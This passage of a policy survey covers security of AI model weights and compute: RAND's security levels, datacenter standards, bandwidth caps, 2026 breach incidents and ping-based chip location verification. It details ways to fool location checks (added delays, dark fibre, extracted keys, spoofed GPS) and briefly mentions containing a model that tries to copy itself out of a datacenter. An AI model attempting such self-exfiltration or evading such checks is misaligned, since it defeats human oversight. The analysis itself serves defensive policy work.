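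A secure enclave still leaves other ways to steal a model. The enclave's program may contain a flaw, or someone may bribe the person who controls the key server. Unencrypted copies left over from training may remain on another machine. A thief could also take the encrypted weights and keep them until the key leaks or the encryption becomes breakable.

An agreement between rival states could not rest on enclaves alone, because the state being verified would have physical control of the hardware and could extract a key to forge reports. The main vendors, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, are American, so China would have to trust companies subject to US law not to have added a backdoor. Attestation also covers only the machines that report, so it would not reveal an undeclared cluster.

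Enclaves might contribute to such an agreement if they sat inside tamper-evident enclosures that inspectors could check. Some newer monitoring designs avoid shared trusted chips. IFP considers today's hardware inadequate for trustworthy verification and proposes a three-year research programme, costing about $30 million, to build a prototype like flexHEG. It expects that chip companies would not develop the technology quickly enough on their own.

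## Datacenter security standards and the interviews behind them

Even with a secure enclave, an AI company depends on guards, locked racks and honest staff to keep attackers away from its hardware. Security standards for whole datacenters set out how much of each a company needs. They also test the early assumption in AI governance that a company can seal a datacenter without stopping its work. The strictest standard is still only a draft, so most of the evidence comes from interviews with security specialists, along with site visits, surveys of older standards and reports of break-ins.

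### Five levels of attacker

Most later work uses the scale from RAND's 2024 study of weight theft, for which RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and the rest were government security specialists, security industry professionals, independent AI experts and insider-threat specialists. RAND listed 38 ways to help steal a model's weights, from cracking passwords to an armed break-in, and experts rated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. Broadly, RAND placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it was meant to stop. Each level also includes the requirements of all the levels below it.

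RAND defined the classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Level | Whom the system should stop | Largest operation in the class |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and company insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access |
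| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

A company gets many of the level 1 protections by using a modern cloud provider. Level 2 requires ordinary good practice everywhere. Level 3 is designed for an attacker who already has some unexpected access, perhaps as an employee, so staff may work with the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult. At level 4, hardware has to enforce the most critical protections, because RAND no longer trusts software to do it. At level 5, stored weights sit on a completely isolated network, everyone near them is supervised, and a thief has to get through eight independent layers of defence, compared with two at level 3. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, and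 that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

The levels look more exact than the evidence behind them. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, and others called this unnecessary or impossible. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the 38 attacks. RAND suspected its ratings might be too low, because many of the national security experts said most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public.

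### Where the companies stood

Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated in a May 2025 talk that most frontier laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3 (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). A few might have started on parts of level 4, and some were much lower. This was an informal personal estimate based on dealing with the companies, which do not publish their levels.

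RAND's more recent report on protecting algorithmic secrets (2026) uses a parallel set of levels. It suggests that most frontier developers might already have many of the measures for the lowest levels and could probably start on level 3. That is consistent with Thiergart's estimate, but it is cautiously worded and isn't based on an audit of any company.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security for *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. It concluded that the datacenters now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, and picked out three neglected kinds of attack:

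- An attacker can measure a chip's power draw or radio emissions to work out its encryption keys. Outside researchers find it hard to study this risk in AI chips because the designs are secret.
- Someone can tamper with cables, cooling equipment or power systems before they reach the building.
- A thief who is already inside can send the weights out through the management network, which technicians use to control servers remotely, instead of the main one.

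Several vendors often share responsibility for preventing these attacks, so each may leave the work to another. IAPS also found that most AI companies don't have to report break-ins. OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the attacker had no connection to a foreign government. Outsiders therefore have little data on how often the companies' defences fail.

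Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government, published an investigation in April 2025 that covered sabotage as well as theft. Gladstone visited a large technology company's datacenter with former special forces members and concluded that a cheap attack could disable such a site for months. It withheld the details, so outsiders can't check this conclusion.

### Slowing the exit

The large size of model weights helps defenders. If a company caps the rate at which data can leave the site where it stores the weights, even a thief with full control of the computers inside has to wait. The time needed is the file's size divided by the rate, where one terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits.

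| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second (one link in Meta's training cluster) | 20 seconds |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 1 kilobit per second | About 250 years |

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft dated March 2026, makes a cap on outgoing bandwidth the last line of defence. The cap must be physical, so that it holds even if an attacker controls the software undetected. The draft leaves each company to set the figure according to the size of its models and the attackers it expects. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was limiting outgoing bandwidth from the systems that hold its model weights, but did not publish the rate.

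A thief could compress the weights by rounding each one from 16 bits to 4, which would cut the wait from 93 days to 23 but make the model somewhat worse. The limit also has to cover every way data can leave, including the management network and disks that people carry out.

The bigger difficulty is the data a company wants to send out. If a token of text takes about 4 bytes, one megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for roughly a thousand people receiving 30 tokens per second each. A public service that produced a million tokens per second would need 32 megabits per second, and at that rate a terabyte could leave in under three days. Images and video would need far more bandwidth.

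This helps explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits in 2024. Some thought the limits were very useful and would barely harm legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very damaging. Both views can be right, depending on how a model is used. The SL5 draft assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, and calls for other controls where it isn't. It also suggests ways to send less, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or combining results before they leave.

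### Secrets that fit in a sentence

A bandwidth limit does almost nothing to protect algorithmic secrets, the methods that make models better or cheaper to train. A 500-character description is about 4,000 bits, which would take four seconds to send at one kilobit per second. An employee could also memorize it.

Secret training methods can be worth more than any single model. Stolen weights give a thief one model to run, but a thief with enough chips, data and engineers can use a stolen training method in every later model. RAND's 2026 report cites research showing that better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

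For that report, RAND consulted 20 experts, half of them in person at a San Francisco workshop in May 2025. RAND identified 44 kinds of attack, including six missing from its earlier list of attacks on model weights. The participants worried most about people, and thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords or careless former employees.

RAND mainly proposes dividing research into compartments so that nobody knows all of it. At the highest security level, staff could not work remotely, would face travel restrictions and might live on site. Experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether expensive physical measures such as soundproofing and radio shielding were necessary, while those from intelligence mostly considered them essential for defending against states. Each group may be generalising from the attacks it has seen, and the most relevant attacks are probably classified.

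### Two incidents in 2026

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents reportedly got in through software from other companies (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The affected systems reportedly included sales, personnel and IT (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

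Cathedral reported reaching salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations with Claude. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

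The agents did not reach Anthropic's weights, so the intrusion is not evidence that the weights were easy to steal. It is more worrying for algorithmic secrets, because researchers discuss their work in internal messages. It also supports RAND's requirement that, from level 3 up, a company's suppliers be as secure as the company itself.

In the other case, an OpenAI engineer was arrested on 9 October 2026 on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by company executives, TechSpot reported. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. But a recorder in a meeting room can capture plans and research ideas, and limits on network traffic would not prevent that. The SL5 draft bans microphones, cameras and wireless devices from protected areas, but the ban would help only if executives held their sensitive meetings there.

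### Why the SL5 draft starts with buildings and chips

The SL5 Task Force wants companies to have the option of adopting level 5 by 2028 or 2029, though it doesn't expect them to adopt it immediately. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the aim as being able to activate level 5 within three to six months of deciding to. A company can change passwords, software and staff rules in that time, but it can't rebuild a datacenter or design a new chip, so the first version of the standard covers only measures that take years to prepare.

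The building rules draw on US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms where people handle highly classified information. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, and pipes or cables passing through must not weaken it. The rules forbid windows unless safety codes require them. Each entrance has two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an authorised person. Racks that process protected models need enough shielding to reduce their radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

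Procurement matters for a similar reason. The draft calls for accelerators that can block the server's main processor from accessing their memory, encrypt their links to one another and resist physical tampering. Chip designers have to include these features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. Current products don't fully meet these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, memory isolation depends on an enclave in the main processor, so the accelerator can't enforce it alone.

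Many of the datacenters that companies will use in 2028 are already under construction. IAPS points out that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, which is sometimes impossible. The timetable for chips looks tight, given how long Petrie and Aarne expected a switch to flexHEG to take, although a single company would need only enough secure chips for its own protected cluster.

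The task force has not settled several questions that affect construction, including whether protected systems need their own rack, room or building, and how to separate the power and cooling they share with other systems. It also asks whether a company's own certification of its buildings would give meaningful assurance, since a government normally inspects such rooms.

### Older standards and the government's draft

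IAPS found no security standard written specifically for AI datacenters, so companies had to rely on general ones. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, examined where those general standards fail. It compared the assumptions behind widely used standards with the design of a cluster that trains frontier models for a single owner.

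Ordinary standards focus on traffic entering and leaving a building. In a training cluster, most traffic passes between accelerators. It moves too fast for normal inspection tools, and there is often nowhere to attach them. Checkpoints are another gap, because each one is a portable copy of the model. The foundation also worries about the small controllers that let technicians restart and update servers remotely, since an attacker who took over the management network could spread through the whole cluster. Operators may hesitate to shut down a cluster to investigate a possible break-in, because doing so wastes expensive computing time.

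The Foundation for American Innovation considers the older standards sound for the systems they were written for, and recommends adding AI-specific requirements to them. The SL5 draft adds such requirements to NIST's main catalogue of security controls.

NIST published its own draft in July 2026, after the Trump administration called for standards for high-security AI datacenters. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, start from NIST's existing guidance on scientific supercomputers and look for what is different about AI. They divide the computing environment into four zones for computing, storage, access and management.

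A law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), lists some of the threats in the draft, including attacks on the public networks that connect datacenters jointly training one model. The proposed safeguards include continuous checks on users and devices, and human approval before a model goes into service. The guidance is voluntary, but the firm expects parts could end up in federal contracts, as happened with earlier NIST publications.

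NIST's draft leaves out buildings, power and cooling systems, supply chains and staff, which a related initiative will cover. These make up most of what the SL5 Task Force wants companies to start on first. At NIST's July 2026 workshop, speakers also presented the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for level 3 and a broader framework from NIST's AI centre. Companies may soon have to choose between several standards in an area that previously had no dedicated one. The European standards body ETSI has also published requirements, which prohibit remote access to the most powerful accounts on AI computing platforms, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*.

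### Adapting government secrecy to an AI company

Governments protect secrets from other states by putting the work on an isolated network in a guarded building and staffing it with people who have security clearances and are told only what they need to know. Thiergart argued in 2025 that much of this would not suit AI companies. The SL5 draft, which Thiergart co-wrote after workshops with datacenter operators and laboratories' security staff, changes each of these measures.

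**Isolation.** The draft still cuts the protected network off from the outside world, but lets it connect several sites. The weights sit in smaller isolated areas of a datacenter called Weight Enclaves, which are distinct from the secure enclaves inside processors. Only tested and signed code can run there. Elsewhere on the protected network, researchers and AI models can run unreviewed code on confined machines, so experiments don't have to wait for review.

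The design has two major drawbacks. First, Weight Enclaves at different sites can't be directly connected, so transfers too large for the bandwidth limit have to travel on encrypted disks. This might make it impossible to train one model across several datacenters. Second, the protected network has no publicly accessible systems, and the draft does not explain how to serve a level 5 model to ordinary customers. The main use case is a company close to automating its own research, which may get more value from using a model for research than from selling access to it.

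RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes sites that could serve a model under very strict security and could be built today with proven technology. They would have limited connectivity, fixed software and few people on site, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Comer and Young (2026) compare the datacenter to a factory in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides on a similar design. They see limited promise in adding controls to a general-purpose site, but think a purpose-built one can balance security and usability. A datacenter with these restrictions can therefore probably do useful work, but much less varied work than an ordinary one.

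Thiergart considered the US security clearance process too slow for the industry, and pointed out that many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens. The draft replaces clearances with five tiers of private vetting. Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the government's, and people in the top two tiers are also interviewed. Only people in the top tier may enter protected areas without an escort, and they must go in groups of at least two. The task force doubts that private vetting can stop a capable state from placing an agent, and asks whether governments will have to help.

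Few leading engineers would agree to "move to the desert", as Thiergart put it, to work beside a remote datacenter. The draft allows secure offices in cities such as San Francisco, connected to the datacenter by encrypted links. Each link needs two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The offices must meet the same building rules as the datacenter. The task force is not sure that any long-distance link can withstand a state's strongest attacks.

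Thiergart expected strict compartments to slow research too much. The draft restricts access to the weights in a tolerable way, mostly by separating people and systems that need direct access from those that don't, which is less disruptive than dividing up the research itself. But RAND's 2026 report treats compartments as the central protection for algorithmic secrets, and at its highest level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, and the draft does not solve the problem of compartmentalizing those ideas without slowing research too much.

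All four changes rest on expert judgement about what laboratories would tolerate, and only a trial could show how much they slow research.

### The case for accepting the costs

Thiergart argues for level 5 for reasons beyond the money a company would lose in a theft. A thief can remove a model's safeguards and use it for anything. If AI systems begin to do most AI research, a rival might gain more from sabotage than from theft, because a laboratory that lost even a few weeks might never catch up. The same defences could help contain a model that tried to copy itself out of the datacenter. Thiergart does not think they could hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, but they might delay its escape.

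In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach that level and warns that AI will make attackers with fewer resources more dangerous. IAPS gives an economic reason for government involvement. A company pays for its own security, but other companies and the public bear part of the harm from a break-in, so the company will tend to spend too little.

In RAND's 2026 study, the experts who wanted strong security mostly accepted that it would be expensive, and those who stressed the expense mostly accepted that it was needed to stop the strongest attackers. They disagreed about whether the secrets were worth protecting at that price. The answer is probably different for weights and algorithms. A dangerous model's weights are a clear target, and a company can protect them without restricting everything its researchers do. Protecting algorithms restricts far more people,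 and RAND considers it an open question whether society is better off when general improvements spread or when companies keep them secret.

The SL5 Task Force's approach makes the decision easier by letting a company pay for shielded buildings and better chips now and put off restrictions on daily work until it has a model that justifies them. But if the company waits too long, a state could place an employee or tamper with equipment first, and keep that access after the restrictions take effect.

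## Checking where chips are

Export regulators have a harder job than an AI company that follows the SL5 draft to guard its own chips. They need to locate chips that other people own, in buildings they may not be able to enter. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it still has no reliable way to track a chip after it is sold. The leading proposal is to send the chip a message over the internet and time the reply. Most of the evidence on whether this would work comes from feasibility studies, vendors' software and testimony to lawmakers.

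### How many chips are smuggled

Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Much smuggling goes undetected, so Epoch AI puts the true total between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with 90 percent confidence. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing capacity. The upper bound is more than five times the lower one, compared with mostly about twice in Epoch AI's estimates of legal sales.

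The range is wide because investigators know only about the schemes they have caught. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, told Tavenner in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the total depends heavily on whether 50 or 90 percent of smuggling goes undetected. Factories outside the United States make most of the chips, which may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user. Each sale is an opportunity to divert them. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found restricted Nvidia chips still reaching China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

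Nvidia was slow to acknowledge that its chips were being smuggled. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and joked that nobody could put a two-ton Grace Blackwell system in a backpack, Fortune reported. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

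### Timing a reply

Much of the current debate goes back to a 2024 proposal, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. IAPS adapted its method from research on cloud storage, where a customer might want to check that a provider had not moved the customer's data to a cheaper country. The method, now usually called ping-based location verification, has four steps:

1. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number that nobody could have predicted.
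2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that particular chip.
4. The landmark uses the time between challenge and reply to calculate the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so

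maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in ms ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km. Each millisecond the chip takes to sign the reply adds 100 km to that bound.

An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away. Making it seem nearer would require a signal faster than the maximum speed assumed in the formula. Radio signals can be that fast, because they travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond. A cautious verifier could therefore set the maximum to the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed.

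| Round trip | Maximum distance at fibre speed | Maximum distance at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 6 ms | 600 km | 900 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 50 ms | 5,000 km | 7,500 km |
| 200 ms | 20,000 km | 30,000 km |

No two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart, so a reply that takes 200 milliseconds rules out nothing.

The stricter speed limit makes it harder for honest owners to prove where their chips are. After trying it on real network timings, IAPS thought that chips close to a landmark might fail the test more than half the time. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. In IAPS's example, a message from Moscow to New York might go through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, covering about 11,000 km instead of 7,500. In its data, a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly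 longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is.

Because of these irregularities, showing that a chip is outside China is much easier than working out exactly where it is. To estimate a position, a verifier has to combine the timings from several landmarks and guess how much of each delay was ordinary congestion, and an attacker can exploit that guesswork. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which added delays moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. An attacker could also rent "dark fibre", a private optical line with no congestion, so that replies arrive sooner than the verifier would expect. IAPS estimated that a line between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month.

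Neither trick defeats a verifier who checks only whether a chip is outside a forbidden country and relies on the hard limit set by the speed of light in fibre. An owner gains nothing by adding delay, because a late reply leaves the chip's location unproven. A signal in dark fibre still can't exceed that speed. CNAS recommended this narrower kind of check in June 2025, and wanted chip designers to provide software that owners could use to prove a chip was not in China.

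### Where the servers stand and who holds the key

A bound of 1,000 km around Singapore excludes mainland China, but the same bound around Seoul includes Qingdao, which is about 600 km away. A landmark in Seoul would need a reply in less than 6 milliseconds to rule out Qingdao, and an even faster one to rule out nearer parts of the Chinese coast. IAPS therefore suggested a few landmarks per region far from restricted countries, such as South America and Africa, but roughly one per major city in East Asia. Fewer than 500 landmarks could cover the world with good accuracy, according to research cited in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

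The landmarks also need protection. A hacker who controls one can make it report a false time, so the speed of light no longer limits how close a chip can appear to be. In one study that IAPS cites, an attacker who manipulated a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km.

The method also fails if the signing key leaves the chip. Suppose a smuggler has a chip in Shenzhen and uses an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer challenges in its place. If the computer has to forward each challenge to Shenzhen for signing, the reply arrives too late, but if it has a copy of the key, it can sign the reply itself and the chip appears to be in Singapore. Location checks therefore work only if the chip's owner can't extract the key. Extracting one could cost about as much as buying an H100, which might deter ordinary smugglers, but a software flaw that exposed many keys at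 once would make the attack cheap.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by the physical quirks of its hardware, so that a stolen key would be useless. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests. Distinguishing hundreds of thousands of GPUs is much harder than distinguishing a handful, so the result shows only that the idea is worth testing further.

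Another idea comes from the chip industry. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, one interviewee describes systems that constantly check for their neighbours, so anyone who wanted to move one unnoticed would have to move its neighbours too. The method does not reveal where the systems are, and a smuggler who diverted an entire shipment would presumably go undetected.

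### Satellites, cameras and inspectors

Satellite positioning is an alternative that is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, but civilian GPS signals are not encrypted and can be faked. IAPS cites researchers who built equipment to do this for about $200. Other researchers used fake signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without the ship's instruments showing anything wrong. GPS signals are also hard to receive inside a datacenter full of metal and electronics. A chip could instead report which wifi networks, phone masts or internet addresses were near it, but an attacker faked that kind of evidence for less than $120.

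The most thorough comparison of the options is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They assessed physical inspection, inspection by video or mail, various kinds of geolocation, and inventory software for verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Only physical inspection and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

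Physical inspectors can be fooled too. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes owners who divert the real chips and then pass audits by displaying replica servers that don't work. An owner who knows when the inspector is coming could also bring the chips back for the day. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) criticises the American bill on location checks for requiring only "periodic" audits, and points out that nuclear inspectors arrive at short notice or at random times.

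CSET compared costs by simulating more than 10 million scenarios. Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. This is probably because a server can check thousands of chips before an inspector reaches the first site. The simulations are weaker evidence of how many smugglers would learn to evade the pings. IAPS thought that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, while CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", perhaps partly because its system includes inspectors to follow up suspicious results.

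CSET recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, start by letting companies choose their methods. After a test period, BIS could require whichever method worked best. CSET expects this to be a central ping-based system, with physical inspections to investigate leads. One organisation would keep track of where every chip should be, even after several resales, and report any chip found elsewhere. A certified third party would run the servers so that no chipmaker would have to police its own customers.

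CSET believes the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays several of them. The checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, so a verifier can't reliably tell neighbouring datacenters apart. A capable adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. The checks also can't show who is using a chip.

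Pings also don't work in isolated datacenters, because a chip with no internet connection can't reply to a landmark's pings. The best-defended sites, such as those built to the SL5 draft, would therefore be the hardest to check this way. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the American bill, considers on-site audits the solution for such sites.

Correctly detecting that a chip has been smuggled to China does not bring it back. Feldgoise expects location checks to help mainly by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive, though he thinks it is impossible to know how many smugglers the extra cost would deter. Investigators could trace a missing chip to the reseller who last had it and stop that company's next order, which would work better than waiting for tips.

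### The Chip Security Act

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, was a particle physicist and designed several computer chips before he entered politics. He was already in Congress in 2020, when Danny Hernandez said he had not seen anyone with a chip-building background working in policy. In 2025 Foster told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. Foster planned a bill that would direct regulators to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up.

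Foster also presented the idea to AI safety researchers in a May 2025 talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025). He described trusted modules that would prove a chip's location by answering cryptographic challenges. He combined this with the expiring licences discussed earlier, and hoped that countries might eventually cooperate on licensing GPUs.

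Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the Chip Security Act that same month, and Foster cosponsored it. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill required advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025 and asked whether its H20 chips contained a backdoor. Nvidia denied it. A few days later, its chief security officer published a statement that Nvidia's chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should never have them, because hackers could exploit them.

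A chip can answer a ping without containing either. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and give nobody access to its data or computations. Nvidia still had some reason to worry about what location checks might lead to. IAPS's original proposal discussed disabling or slowing chips that failed the check, and Foster wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting. A Chinese customer could reasonably suspect that a chip that reports its location might one day be shut down remotely.

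Critics also questioned whether tracking was technically feasible. One, writing for Tech Policy Press in May 2025, called real-time tracking infeasible at scale because chips sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque infrastructure. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

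*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports demonstrations of delay-based location checks on H100s. Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, told AI Frontiers that adding the feature would probably not take Nvidia much work, since the chips already have the communication hardware they need and a firmware update could do the rest.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's version of the bill, from the same month as the association's objection, also requires less than the objection suggests. The passage Rehman quotes requires mechanisms only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques feasible when the law takes effect. The Commerce Department would choose among several options, including audits, and would have up to a year to impose them.

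In November 2026 Foster told MIT Technology Review about his technical discussions with Nvidia. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he said the company's representatives responded to the proposed measures with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone is weak evidence. But he has the background to understand what the engineers told him, and Nvidia's own product supports his account.

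The two sides may also have meant different things by "feasible". Nvidia can clearly make a chip report roughly where it is, but nobody has yet shown that such a report would withstand a determined smuggler with a laboratory.

The bill had not become law by the start of December 2026. On 26 March the House committee cleared it for a full House vote, and by November negotiators were considering adding it to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* objects that this route is hindering debate on the proposal. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require an advanced GPU to have a valid licence before it could connect.

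### Nvidia's own software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for customers to monitor the health of their GPUs. APH Networks' *Nvidia Develops Location Tech for Blackwell Chips* explains that it could also show which country a chip was in. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software estimates a chip's location from communication delays and operating data from the server. When MIT Technology Review asked in October 2026 whether the tool could prevent smuggling, Nvidia did not answer directly. It called the known diversion "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's existing computing capacity.

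Nvidia changed its position within weeks, under pressure from Congress over its sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities are investigating for smuggling. Megaspeed says that no verifiable evidence supports the reports about its business. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Three days later, Huang (2026) told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that Nvidia had developed the software to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company could stop it alone.

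*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free and covers more than 100,000 datacenter GPUs. That is less than a sixth of the number of H100s and H200s that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2024 alone. According to Voltgrid News, the attestation the software relies on works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the H100. Nvidia has not announced when the requirement will start or what will happen to a company that refuses.

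The arrangement also differs from the one CSET recommends, because Nvidia is checking the customers who provide its revenue. Smugglers will not volunteer to install the software, but requiring it for a whole class of buyers could still help, because a company that bought 10,000 chips and reported only 6,000 would have to account for the rest. Some buyers seem willing to comply. Richard Rudometkin, of the server supplier International Computer Concepts, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers in Malaysia get approval for GPUs.

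### Users in another country

A Chinese company that can rent a chip abroad does not need to smuggle one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that American rules prevent from importing chips. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complains that Chinese developers reportedly use advanced American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips could all pass a location check, and so could chips in the United States, where BISI notes that Chinese companies can legally buy the same chip models that Washington bars from export.

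BIS issued a rule on remote access in November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a licence requirement for advanced chips in datacenters that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Martin reports that exporters need licences to send such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Nvidia promised to apply the rule worldwide and asked Congress to give the rule a firmer basis in law. Rudometkin supported the aim but worried about "vilifying an entire region", since customers who had already passed background checks now faced another round of compliance.

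Regulators can't enforce the rule without knowing who the customers are. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats identifying the customer, checking a chip's location and checking what the chip is used for as three separate tasks. A cloud provider can examine a customer's identity documents and payments, but the customer may be a shell company acting for someone else. Pinging the chip doesn't help identify the real customer, because the response is the same whoever has rented it.

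A chip's location is even less informative for verifying an agreement between states. A government that wanted to exceed a limit on training could do so in a datacenter it had declared, with chips it had bought legally and never moved. To catch it, a verifier would have to find out what the chips were computing.

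## Monitoring a datacenter from outside its chips

A verifier could get information about what a chip is computing from the chip itself, but that raises the earlier doubts about chips that report on their owners. It could instead monitor the data entering and leaving through the cables. The evidence for this second approach is mostly engineering estimates based on the prices of commercial parts and the speeds of existing links. Engineers have built small pilots, but apparently nobody has yet monitored a large working datacenter this way.

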